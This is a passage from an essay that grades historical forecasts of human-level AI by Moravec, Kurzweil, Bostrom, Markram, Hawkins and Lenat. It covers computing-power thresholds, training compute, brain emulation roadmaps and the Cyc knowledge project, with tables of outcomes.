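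Kurzweil and Moravec both saw computing power per dollar doubling every year in the late 1990s, but only Kurzweil's forecast depended on that rate continuing. Moravec's example of a good laptop in 1999 provided about 500 MIPS for $1,600, or roughly 310 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 10¹⁶ operations a second per $1,000 from that level by 2023 would have taken 25 doublings in 24 years. The 2025 card represents about 17 doublings in 25 years, or one every year and a half.

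At that rate, Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second would be available for $1,000 in about 2026. His dates allowed for a slowdown. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 30 or 40 years for a millionfold improvement, which implies a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, although he had just reported that computing power was doubling every year.

Moravec was less accurate about how engineers would keep the trend going. He expected manufacturers to move to components that work by quantum interference, perhaps within about a decade. They kept improving ordinary transistors instead, and Nvidia and others put thousands of simple processors on a single graphics chip. Bostrom had listed parallel designs among the likely ways forward, since the brain also does many things at once.

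Moravec and Bostrom were both badly wrong about memory. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and that the brain seemed to fit the same ratio, with one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. By this rule the $999 card should have about 56 terabytes of memory. It has 16 gigabytes, about 3,500 times less. Bostrom thought that building enough memory was almost certainly not much harder than building a fast enough processor. If a forecast assumes that matching the brain takes one byte per synapse, the speed of cheap hardware in 2025 doesn't show that the hardware problem is nearly solved.

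### Who would pay for the computers

Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2008, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He saw no reason for an owner to tie up a rare $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, perhaps when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that AI research would have to wait until then.

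In the published exchange, commenter David Villa suggested that a demonstration might be worth $20 million, especially if a slightly larger sum could take the machine beyond human level. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that hardly anyone outside a small circle expected it to pay off. He was content to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

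Moravec was right for about fourteen years. IBM and its customers used Blue Gene/L mainly for scientific calculations, and AlexNet's developers trained it in 2012 on two graphics cards made for computer games. Cheap hardware therefore set off the revival of neural networks, much as he had expected. After that, companies stopped waiting for prices to fall. By 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter, hundreds of times what Villa had proposed for the entire effort.

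In his economic argument, Moravec compared the cost of a supercomputer with the cost of one worker. He overlooked his own observation that developers had spent months or years training the speech programs of the day, but each customer's copy was then "born" fully educated. Once developers can copy a trained program, they can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses it. A company may sensibly spend billions of dollars on a program that does a little work for each of a hundred million customers.

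Elsewhere in the exchange, he did consider commercial funding. He thought Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and he hoped mass-market household robots would attract investment "dwarfing any government program". Investment on that scale came, but mostly for programs that produce text and computer code.

### Training compute and a human lifetime

The threshold of 10¹⁴ is the speed needed to run a mind, while most of the recent growth in computing has gone into training. Moravec expected training and running to happen on different machines. He described big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would process large training data sets and copy the results into many smaller machines. Developers now work in much the same way.

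Yudkowsky defends Moravec by arguing that he could not have known in 1988 that AI would come to depend on huge training runs. This is fair to the 1988 book, but ten years later Moravec described quite clearly how a factory computer would train a robot, and suggested that the factory computer would be 1,000 times as fast as the robot's. If the robot's computer performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the factory computer performs 10¹⁷, and a year of training takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used more than 150 times as many operations.

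A second comparison uses the brain's own learning time. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by Moravec's estimate a brain has performed this many operations by that age:

10¹⁴ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

None of the three forecasters used this as a threshold, although Cotra's 2020 report includes a similar comparison. The table gives the approximate training compute of some well-known models in brain lifetimes, using three estimates of the brain's speed.

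| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | At 10¹⁴ a second (Moravec) | At 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | At 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000005 | Far less | Far less |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |

By Moravec's estimate, training runs in 2020 first used more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but made elementary mistakes in reasoning, so a lifetime of computing was not enough for human-level reasoning with that year's methods. By Bostrom's upper figure, the largest runs have only recently passed a lifetime, so we can't conclude much from the comparison yet. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before birth, just as a training total leaves out the years researchers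 spent finding a good design.

Running a trained model takes surprisingly little computing power. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, uses about 37 billion parameters to produce each token. At roughly two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second, running it takes about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, one twenty-fifth of Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. The model solves hard mathematical problems at this speed, which suggests that Moravec's threshold was not absurdly low for running a program that reasons in text. It doesn't show that 10¹⁴ is more than enough for everything a person does, because the model cannot see or control a body, tasks that occupy a large part of the brain.

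### Whether the brain's power is a usable threshold

Yudkowsky rejects all such thresholds. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computing power seriously only because they know less about it.

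He expects a difference because neurons are much slower than chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do any quick task in about a hundred successive steps, with vast numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A designer who understood intelligence well could use this to build a mind with fewer operations than the brain needs, though one who understood it poorly might need far more.

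The amount of computing required for AI falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the rising supply of computing meets that requirement. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters can't infer the requirement from the brain, because evolution produced the brain by methods unlike those of engineers.

He also describes a time when extra computing power was of little use. In 2007 a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. A modern developer would use the same computing power for one larger model, but researchers at the time had no standard way to make a much larger model work better. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's threshold in 2005.

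Several researchers defended the emphasis on hardware in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI and its software had grown by only a few. He concluded that forecasters who work from inputs should give computing the most attention. He added that some improvements in software depend on hardware, since many new methods work poorly on old machines.

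Vanessa Kosoy doubted that computing power could replace ideas. She asked whether anyone could match GPT-3 by giving more computing power to a chatbot like ELIZA, the 1960s program that replied with scripted phrases. Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range within which extra computing power helps, that the gains shrink quickly beyond it, and that new methods mostly extend the range. On this view, researchers find a method that can use new computing power fairly soon after it becomes available. Kosoy replied that she saw no reason for such different methods to fall on one smooth curve.

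Paul Christiano offered some evidence from chess, using the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. With modern methods, a programmer could have won for about one-fiftieth of the computing cost. With modern hardware and the old methods, the cost would have fallen far more than a thousandfold. Hardware contributed more by this measure, but methods contributed more if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because no realistic amount of computing would bring the old programs up to that level.

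Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support Shulman and Xu. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as the models became larger, so a researcher with the computers of 2010 would have seen much less reason to adopt it. Methods seem to follow hardware to a large extent, which makes a strong case for computing as a driver of AI progress.

The case for treating the brain's computing power as a threshold is much weaker. The writer Gwern Branwen defended Moravec by saying that he treated computing power as a prerequisite, with serious research beginning only once researchers had enough of it. This is probably the right reading of the 1998 paper, but it means the forecast doesn't include how long that research would take. Yudkowsky's argument omits this too. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary so widely that one of them is likely to fit almost any outcome. Even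 the gap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ is 13 doublings, or about 20 years at the rate of recent decades.

Yudkowsky reluctantly offers a better way to use biology. Someone who knew nothing about designing minds might have to repeat the whole of evolution, which one estimate puts at around 10⁴³ operations, while someone who knew a great deal might need only as much computing as one brain uses in a lifetime. The requirement should fall from the first figure towards the second as knowledge improves, though this doesn't establish where between them human-level AI lies. The largest training runs, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, are already much closer to the second figure.

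His scepticism also led him to predict in 2021 that scaling up the GPT design with the training methods of the day would mostly level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a GPT-4. Taken literally, this is hard to test because developers added new kinds of training, above all reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But if he meant that the GPT design would soon stall, he was wrong, because models built on the same basic design went far beyond that level.

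### Grades for the computing-power forecasts

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec proposed a test of the link between computing power and ability. If he was wrong, researchers would find animal or human skills that robots still lacked after they had enough computing power. He expected that by 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS would have the abilities of a lizard and do almost any simple chore, including dusting and taking out the garbage. Laptops had that much power by 2010, but the home robots on sale could do little more than vacuum. In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec had warned that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run".

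He also expected reasoning to come last, when programmers added it to robots that already had the skills of a monkey. Language models learned to prove theorems without first acquiring those skills. His 1998 paper fits this history better, because it compares progress to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and reaches movement and social interaction last.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
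|---|---|---|
| AI improves as its researchers get more computing (Moravec) | Held | Training compute and ability rose together, with help from better methods and data |
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ and then 10¹⁷ on schedule (Bostrom) | Held | They did so in 2005 and 2018 |
| Home computers reach 10¹⁴ before 2030 (Moravec) | Not yet testable | A $999 card was within a factor of two in 2025 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ by about 2023 (Kurzweil) | Failed | Prices fell too slowly |
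| Memory keeps pace with speed (Moravec) | Failed | Cheap processors have thousands of times less than he expected |
| AI must wait for cheap computers (Moravec) | Held in part | True until about 2012, after which budgets rose enormously |
| Learning replaces hand-written programs (Moravec) | Held | The leading systems learn from data |
| Large computers train programs that smaller ones run (Moravec) | Held | Developers now work this way, with even larger training runs |
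| Lizard-level robots by 2010 (Moravec) | Failed | The computing was available but the skills were not |
| 10¹⁴ operations a second is enough for a human-level mind (Moravec) | Not yet testable | Nobody has built such a mind at any speed |
| Computers pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kurzweil) | Not yet testable | The date has not arrived, and the grade will depend on the rules of the test |

Kurzweil based his forecast of human-level AI in 2029 partly on a curve showing how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Developers did not need a $1,000 computer that could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, because they could buy thousands of expensive chips instead. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, developers will have reached it through spending that his curve did not include.

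## Forecasts based on understanding or copying the brain

Bostrom and Kurzweil both expected fast computers to get their software from the brain. Forecasts based on computing power left open where the software would come from, and the brain seemed a natural source because it is the only working example of general intelligence. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, described two ways to do it. Researchers could discover how the brain learns and build a machine on the same principles, which would start with roughly a toddler's ability to learn and would have to be taught. Or they could scan a particular person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer, without understanding how it thinks.

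Building AI from the brain's principles and copying the brain are separate mechanisms, and one can fail without the other failing. The first requires a theory of how the brain works, while the second requires an enormous number of measurements and a good model of each small part of the brain.

### Bostrom's software argument

In the 1998 paper that contains his hardware dates, Bostrom wrote that a brain-like machine would need learning rules, an initial network structure and plenty of sensory input as well as hardware.

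He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. He expected it to work in combination with at least one other rule, based on reward.

The initial structure was a more serious problem. If evolution had wired a unique and complicated circuit into the brain for each ability, engineers would have to copy all of them. Bostrom acknowledged that this could make his forecast wrong, then gave reasons to doubt it. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who lost their sight early in life can use the visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same from one region to another.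 Whales have larger cortices than people, so size alone can't explain human thought. But Bostrom argued that human brains had evolved too quickly for the difference to involve much detailed wiring.

Sensory input seemed easy, because engineers already had cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in fifteen years, or by 2012.

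This knowledge also affected Bostrom's hardware threshold. Moravec's lower figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second would be enough only if programmers could replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with efficient shortcuts. Bostrom pointed out that they might not be able to find them until they had built a whole artificial brain, which would be too late to bring the date forward.

Bostrom had little hope for backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks. A program compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly. He wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. He also doubted that anyone could supply the right answers outside a few specialized tasks.

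### Hawkins's theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, made a more specific proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next. If someone moved your front doorknob a few centimetres while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your brain had predicted where your hand would meet it.

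Hawkins built on a 1978 suggestion by the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle that every region of the cortex carries out the same basic procedure. In Hawkins's version, the regions form a hierarchy in which lower regions recognize short sequences and pass them up, and higher regions send predictions back down. He thought most neural networks of that period left out important aspects of the brain, including time, feedback and the layout of the cortex.

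He also estimated that the memory needed was 8 terabytes, allowing two bits for each of the cortex's synapses, the connections between neurons, which he put at about 32 trillion. That much memory was already affordable, so in his causal model the missing ingredient was a theory of the cortex. In 2005 he co-founded a company, Numenta, to turn his own theory into software.

### How the links turned out

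Bostrom was right that a few general learning rules can produce a wide range of abilities. Developers train language models mainly by having them predict text and by rewarding successful attempts at problems. They also use much the same transformer design for text, images and sound, which fits the view that a learner needs little task-specific structure.

Bostrom underestimated how large a network backpropagation could practically train. AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons in 2012, a couple of hundred times more than he thought practical, and later networks are far larger. Developers still use backpropagation to train all the leading systems.

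His observation about cost was fair. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and developers who follow the Chinchilla rule increase the text in proportion to the parameters. A network 100 times as large therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train. But the method kept working at that size, and companies were willing to pay for the computation. In the 1990s, the correction signal did tend to fade or explode on its way back through networks with many layers. Engineers fixed this with better starting values, simpler units and shortcut connections between layers, without replacing backpropagation.

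Supplying the right answers was a smaller problem than he feared. When a network learns to predict text, the next word on the page is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. As a result, developers also got their rich input mostly from writing rather than from cameras and robot limbs, and they put great effort into selecting that writing.

Hawkins can claim some success too, because prediction became the main training goal for language models. But language researchers had trained programs to predict words for speech recognition long before 2004. None of the leading systems runs on Numenta's theory, and a transformer lacks most of what Hawkins considered essential. It has nothing like the layout of the cortex, and its higher layers send no predictions to its lower ones while it computes the next word.

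Bostrom's date could easily mislead a grader. AlexNet won its contest in 2012, when he thought neuroscientists might know enough, but its developers had used the method he doubted and had not been waiting for a discovery about the brain. Like the linguist in the translation example, he would get credit for a year that had little to do with the driver he proposed.

### What AI took from brain research

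There is a good case that neuroscience deserves more credit. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces ChatGPT to "connectionist" designs of the 1950s and 1960s, which modelled intelligence as a web of simple neurons. Those designs descend from the simplified neuron that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described in 1943. Convolutional networks also have a biological origin. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in small parts of the scene, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on that pattern. The zip-code reader of 1990 used a similar arrangement.

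Reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward. In the 1990s it influenced neuroscience in turn, when neuroscientists found that the activity of some dopamine neurons matched an error signal that computer scientists had already put into their learning programs. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin also used the replay of stored experiences for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's 2015 paper on a network that learned Atari games used the same technique and compared it to activity in the hippocampus.

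Most of the ideas AI took from neuroscience are older than the forecasts, whereas Bostrom's causal link was about what neuroscientists would discover after 1998. As a counterfactual check, if brain research had stopped in 1990, it's hard to name a part of a 2026 language model that would be missing. Backpropagation and convolutional networks already existed in 1990, the transformer came out of work on machine translation, and researchers found the scaling laws by measuring training runs.

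The brain may have mattered more as encouragement to researchers. Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks during decades when most of the field had given up on them, partly because the brain showed that networks of simple units could be intelligent. An auditor can't measure that influence, but it didn't depend on new findings about the brain.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
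| A few general learning rules can produce broad abilities (Bostrom) | Held | Prediction and reward do most of the work |
| A learner needs little built-in structure for each task (Bostrom, Hawkins) | Held | One network design handles text, images and sound |
| Neuroscientists supply the rules and structure by about 2012 (Bostrom) | Failed | Engineers found them, using some much older ideas about the brain |
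| Backpropagation scales badly (Bostrom) | Failed | It trains the largest networks |
| Sensory input is easy to provide (Bostrom) | Held in part | The equipment existed, but most of the useful data was text, and selecting it took great effort |
| Intelligence depends on prediction (Hawkins) | Held in part | Prediction was the most productive training goal, but learning from reward added a lot |
| Machines need the feedback and layout of the cortex (Hawkins) | Failed | Transformers have neither |

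### The 2008 roadmap for copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the most careful plan for copying a brain, based on a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a reader asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, or could report that there wasn't one.

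The roadmap has three stages. Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and photograph the slices under a microscope. Software then traces the neurons through the images, finds the synapses and estimates the properties of each part. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could copy a brain without understanding how the whole brain works. The engineers would need a complete list of its parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail below which the finer workings don't affect the result. Computers have such a level, so someone can emulate an old computer by copying its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged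 that their roadmap fails if the brain has no such level.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. The table shows some of the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The roadmap gives two dates for each level because the price of supercomputing had been falling faster than the price of ordinary computing.

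| Level | What the program tracks | Operations a second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

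The levels of detail that the workshop favoured differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require, so uncertainty about which level is needed affects the date more than any likely error in the price trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the ordinary trend, this holds only for a very large project, because the date is 2049 with a budget of $1 billion but 2068 with $1 million.

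The faster trend did not continue. Level 4 requires 10¹⁸ operations a second, which $1 million was supposed to buy by 2019. In 2025 the same sum bought about a thousand of the $999 graphics cards used earlier to check Kurzweil's forecast. Together they perform 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about one-eighteenth of the requirement. They have 16 terabytes of memory in total, one five-hundredth of the 8,000 the roadmap calls for at this level.

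Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a harder problem than memory, but Zanichelli and colleagues now find the opposite for mammals. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single advanced chip can perform, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times more than such a chip has.

### Markram's ten-year promise

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made the boldest forecast of this kind. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL, working with IBM. Its initial goal was to model one column of cortex containing 10,000 detailed neurons within two or three years. In a postscript that year, Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his upper threshold of 10¹⁷.

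Markram's dates changed quickly. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him in 2006 as thinking the human brain model might not be finished "in our lifetime". At the TEDGlobal conference in July 2009, he told the audience, "We can do it within 10 years", and promised that a hologram would come and talk to them if the work succeeded. Orbiter (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary of the talk that the work had not succeeded.

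Markram made a similar claim for the Human Brain Project, a European programme he led from its start in 2013. He said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the European Union and other funders promised €1 billion and provided €607 million. More than 150 scientists signed a letter in 2014 protesting the project's management and direction, and its board replaced the leadership the following year. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

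The programme did produce useful science. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions, built a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and began a trial with 356 people to test whether computer models of patients' brains could guide epilepsy surgery. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a strongly favourable official assessment of the whole programme. However, the programme did not produce the simulated brain that had been forecast.

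The shortfall in funding seems unlikely to explain the failure, because money would not have supplied the missing facts about how individual human neurons connect and behave. The size of the promise may have had more to do with funding than with evidence. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Nature, which first published the Scientific American article, that the project might not have won its money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Auditors should note when a forecaster is also asking for funds, as in every grant proposal.

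Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024 and turned to modelling the mouse brain. The project's *Press Resources* gives totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that the models represent average mouse tissue and are not exact copies of one brain. Software inferred much of the wiring from general rules. Such a model can help researchers test ideas, but by the roadmap's definition it is not an emulation of any individual mouse.

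### Brain mapping and emulation by 2026

The roadmap predicted that progress would run from small nervous systems to large ones. The table shows how far researchers had come by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Most of the neuron counts come from the online edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
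|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten worms | About half | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% | Predict activity in an eye-movement circuit |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
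| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Very simplified tests at close to full scale |

The worm is the clearest test of copying, because biologists published its wiring in 1986. David Dalrymple, a researcher who planned to work out the rest by stimulating living worms' neurons with light, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open in 2025 and that Dalrymple had given up his project. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), neuroscientists still describe the worm as the place for "a first actual attempt".

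A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what each connection does. A connection's strength, its timing and the chemicals that alter it can all affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons because the cells were so small, and they listed the step from structure to function as a major uncertainty.

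Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Researchers used its wiring to model the whole brain with very simple neurons, each of which adds up incoming signals, slowly loses charge and fires when the total passes a limit. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in certain feeding and grooming responses. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* notes that the model had no body. The model also lacked most of the chemistry that changes how a fly behaves when it is hungry or frightened. Wiring seems to be a fairly good guide to how some circuits behave, but nobody knows whether this will hold for learning or for mammals.

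The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm, in today's money, to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million to photograph a mouse brain, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. For small volumes of mammalian brain, AI programs have since reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging.

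Recording living brains is harder to speed up because the animal has to survive the measurement. No one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in the worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and that a lack of good experimental data is the main barrier to better models.

The slow growth of brain data largely explains why AI's software did not come from the brain. The training compute of the largest models grew 4.4-fold a year after 2010, increasing as much in thirteen months as brain data did in ten years. Developers could improve their programs by buying more chips and collecting more text, while researchers trying to copy a brain had to invent new microscopes and new ways of labelling cells.

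The roadmap partly anticipated this. It said that AI might overtake emulation, and suggested that powerful AI could then speed up neuroscience. Programs that trace neurons are an early example of this. Some forecasters hoped that tiny robots would scan the brain from inside, and the economist Robin Hanson expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but the roadmap did not depend on either idea.

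| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can attempt an invertebrate emulation with 2008 technology (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Held in part | They could try, but lacked the measurements to succeed |
| A scan reveals enough to work out what each part does (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Held in part | The fly's wiring predicts some circuits, but wiring alone has not been enough for the worm |
| Computing speed and money for scanning are the main limits (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Held in part | Scanning a mammal is still expensive, but memory and data on living brains are short too |
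| Human emulation is possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Not yet testable | The date is decades away, and the necessary level is unknown |
| A simulated human brain within ten years (Markram) | Failed | Neither the 2009 nor the 2013 promise came true |

### Sceptics who accepted the premise

Neuroscientists often found these forecasts absurd. *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008), a science journalist's article for IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity, collected their objections. The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel told Horgan that no one had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Another laureate, Gerald Edelman, stressed that every brain is unique and never responds in exactly the same way twice.

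Horgan agreed that supercomputers would probably pass 10¹⁶ operations a second within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. His objection was about the software. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his 2016 update, calls the missing piece the neural code, meaning the rules that turn electrical pulses into perceptions and memories. Suppose a neuron can either fire (1) or stay silent (0) in each of six moments. The patterns 010101 and 100011 each contain three pulses, so they mean the same thing if only the number of pulses matters, but they can mean different things if timing matters. Neuroscientists had evidence for several such codes but did not agree on which the brain uses, or whether it uses only one.

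As an argument about AI, this has three steps: an intelligent machine needs the brain's software, neuroscientists are nowhere near finding it, and therefore intelligent machines are a long way off. The claim about neuroscience held up well and was much more accurate than Bostrom's guess of 2012. But the first step failed, as it did for Bostrom, because engineers found another source of software.

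One of Horgan's own examples shows how quickly this happened. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky admitted to him that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Four years later, although nobody had deciphered the neural code, AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them breeds of dog.

Some sceptics avoided the mistake of basing their doubts entirely on progress in neuroscience. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote that we were still very far from knowing how to build a conscious machine, but they described two ways to try, copying the mammalian brain or evolving a machine. Koch later wrote in Scientific American that the rapid improvement in games, translation and speech came from deep neural networks and the technology industry's enormous computing resources.

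Horgan was mainly attacking the idea that people would soon merge with computers or upload their minds, so a grader should record that reading separately. His argument is stronger on that reading, since uploading a person does require information from that person's brain, and no one is close to obtaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom would still reject his claim that uploading requires the neural code, because they think a copy with the right parts and local rules would use the code whether or not anyone had deciphered it. Research on the worm can't settle this disagreement yet, because many of the measurements needed for a faithful copy are still missing.

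## Forecasts based on hand-built knowledge and reasoning programs

Bostrom and Kurzweil hoped to base AI's software on the brain, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, thought people could write down most of what a machine needed. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American companies, to enter common sense into a computer. He worked on it for almost forty years, so his causal model has been tested for an unusually long time.

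### A million concepts, then reading

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, set out the model in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which they presented at a conference in 1987 and expanded for a journal in 1991. Their main evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Chemists' rules cut this to about a million, and further rules for interpreting data from one more instrument left one. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains, and that AI did not need any undiscovered method of reasoning.

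Expert systems still failed badly outside their specialities. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles after a user entered a 1969 Chevrolet as the patient and reported reddish-brown spots on the body. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought broad general knowledge would prevent such mistakes, because a program could fall back on it or draw analogies from it.

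The obvious way to supply that knowledge was to have the program read, but reading takes common sense too. In "The ink is in the pen", the pen is for writing. In "The box is in the pen", it is an enclosure, and a reader knows this from the sizes of boxes and pens. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to break the circle by hand, in three stages:

1. People enter a large body of general knowledge, which takes about ten years.
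2. The program then learns faster by reading than people can type. After about ten more years it has the breadth and depth of human knowledge.
3. Once it knows what humanity knows, it learns more by doing its own research.

Lenat and Feigenbaum put the threshold at just under a million frames, where a frame is a record of one concept and its properties. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another came from Minsky, who supposed that people store four memories an hour, or 800,000 over the 200,000 hours before the age of 21. A third, from a Japanese dictionary project, was similar. All three depend on the assumption that common sense consists of separate, countable items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 20 to 50% of the total might be enough, and they budgeted 200 person-years and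 $50 million.

Lenat's staff went through encyclopedia articles and entered what each writer had taken for granted. Lenat's *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* gives the example of a passage reporting that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened by the news. Readers can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon only because they know that people live for one continuous stretch of time and have to be alive to feel sad.

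Counting from 1984, the hand-entry stage should have ended in about 1994 and the reading stage in about 2004. The 1987 paper suggests that the whole programme might be possible before 2000, which conflicts with those dates. A grader should use the ten-year stages, because the authors ranked their claims by confidence and put the end-of-century date last.

### What happened to Cyc

The table follows the project through assertions, which are single facts or rules.

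| Year | Size of Cyc | Total work | What Lenat expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100,000 concepts, 1 million assertions | 100 person-years | Rapid progress in reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | Not stated | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |
| 2016 | More than 15 million assertions | Not stated | Mostly specialized knowledge left to add |
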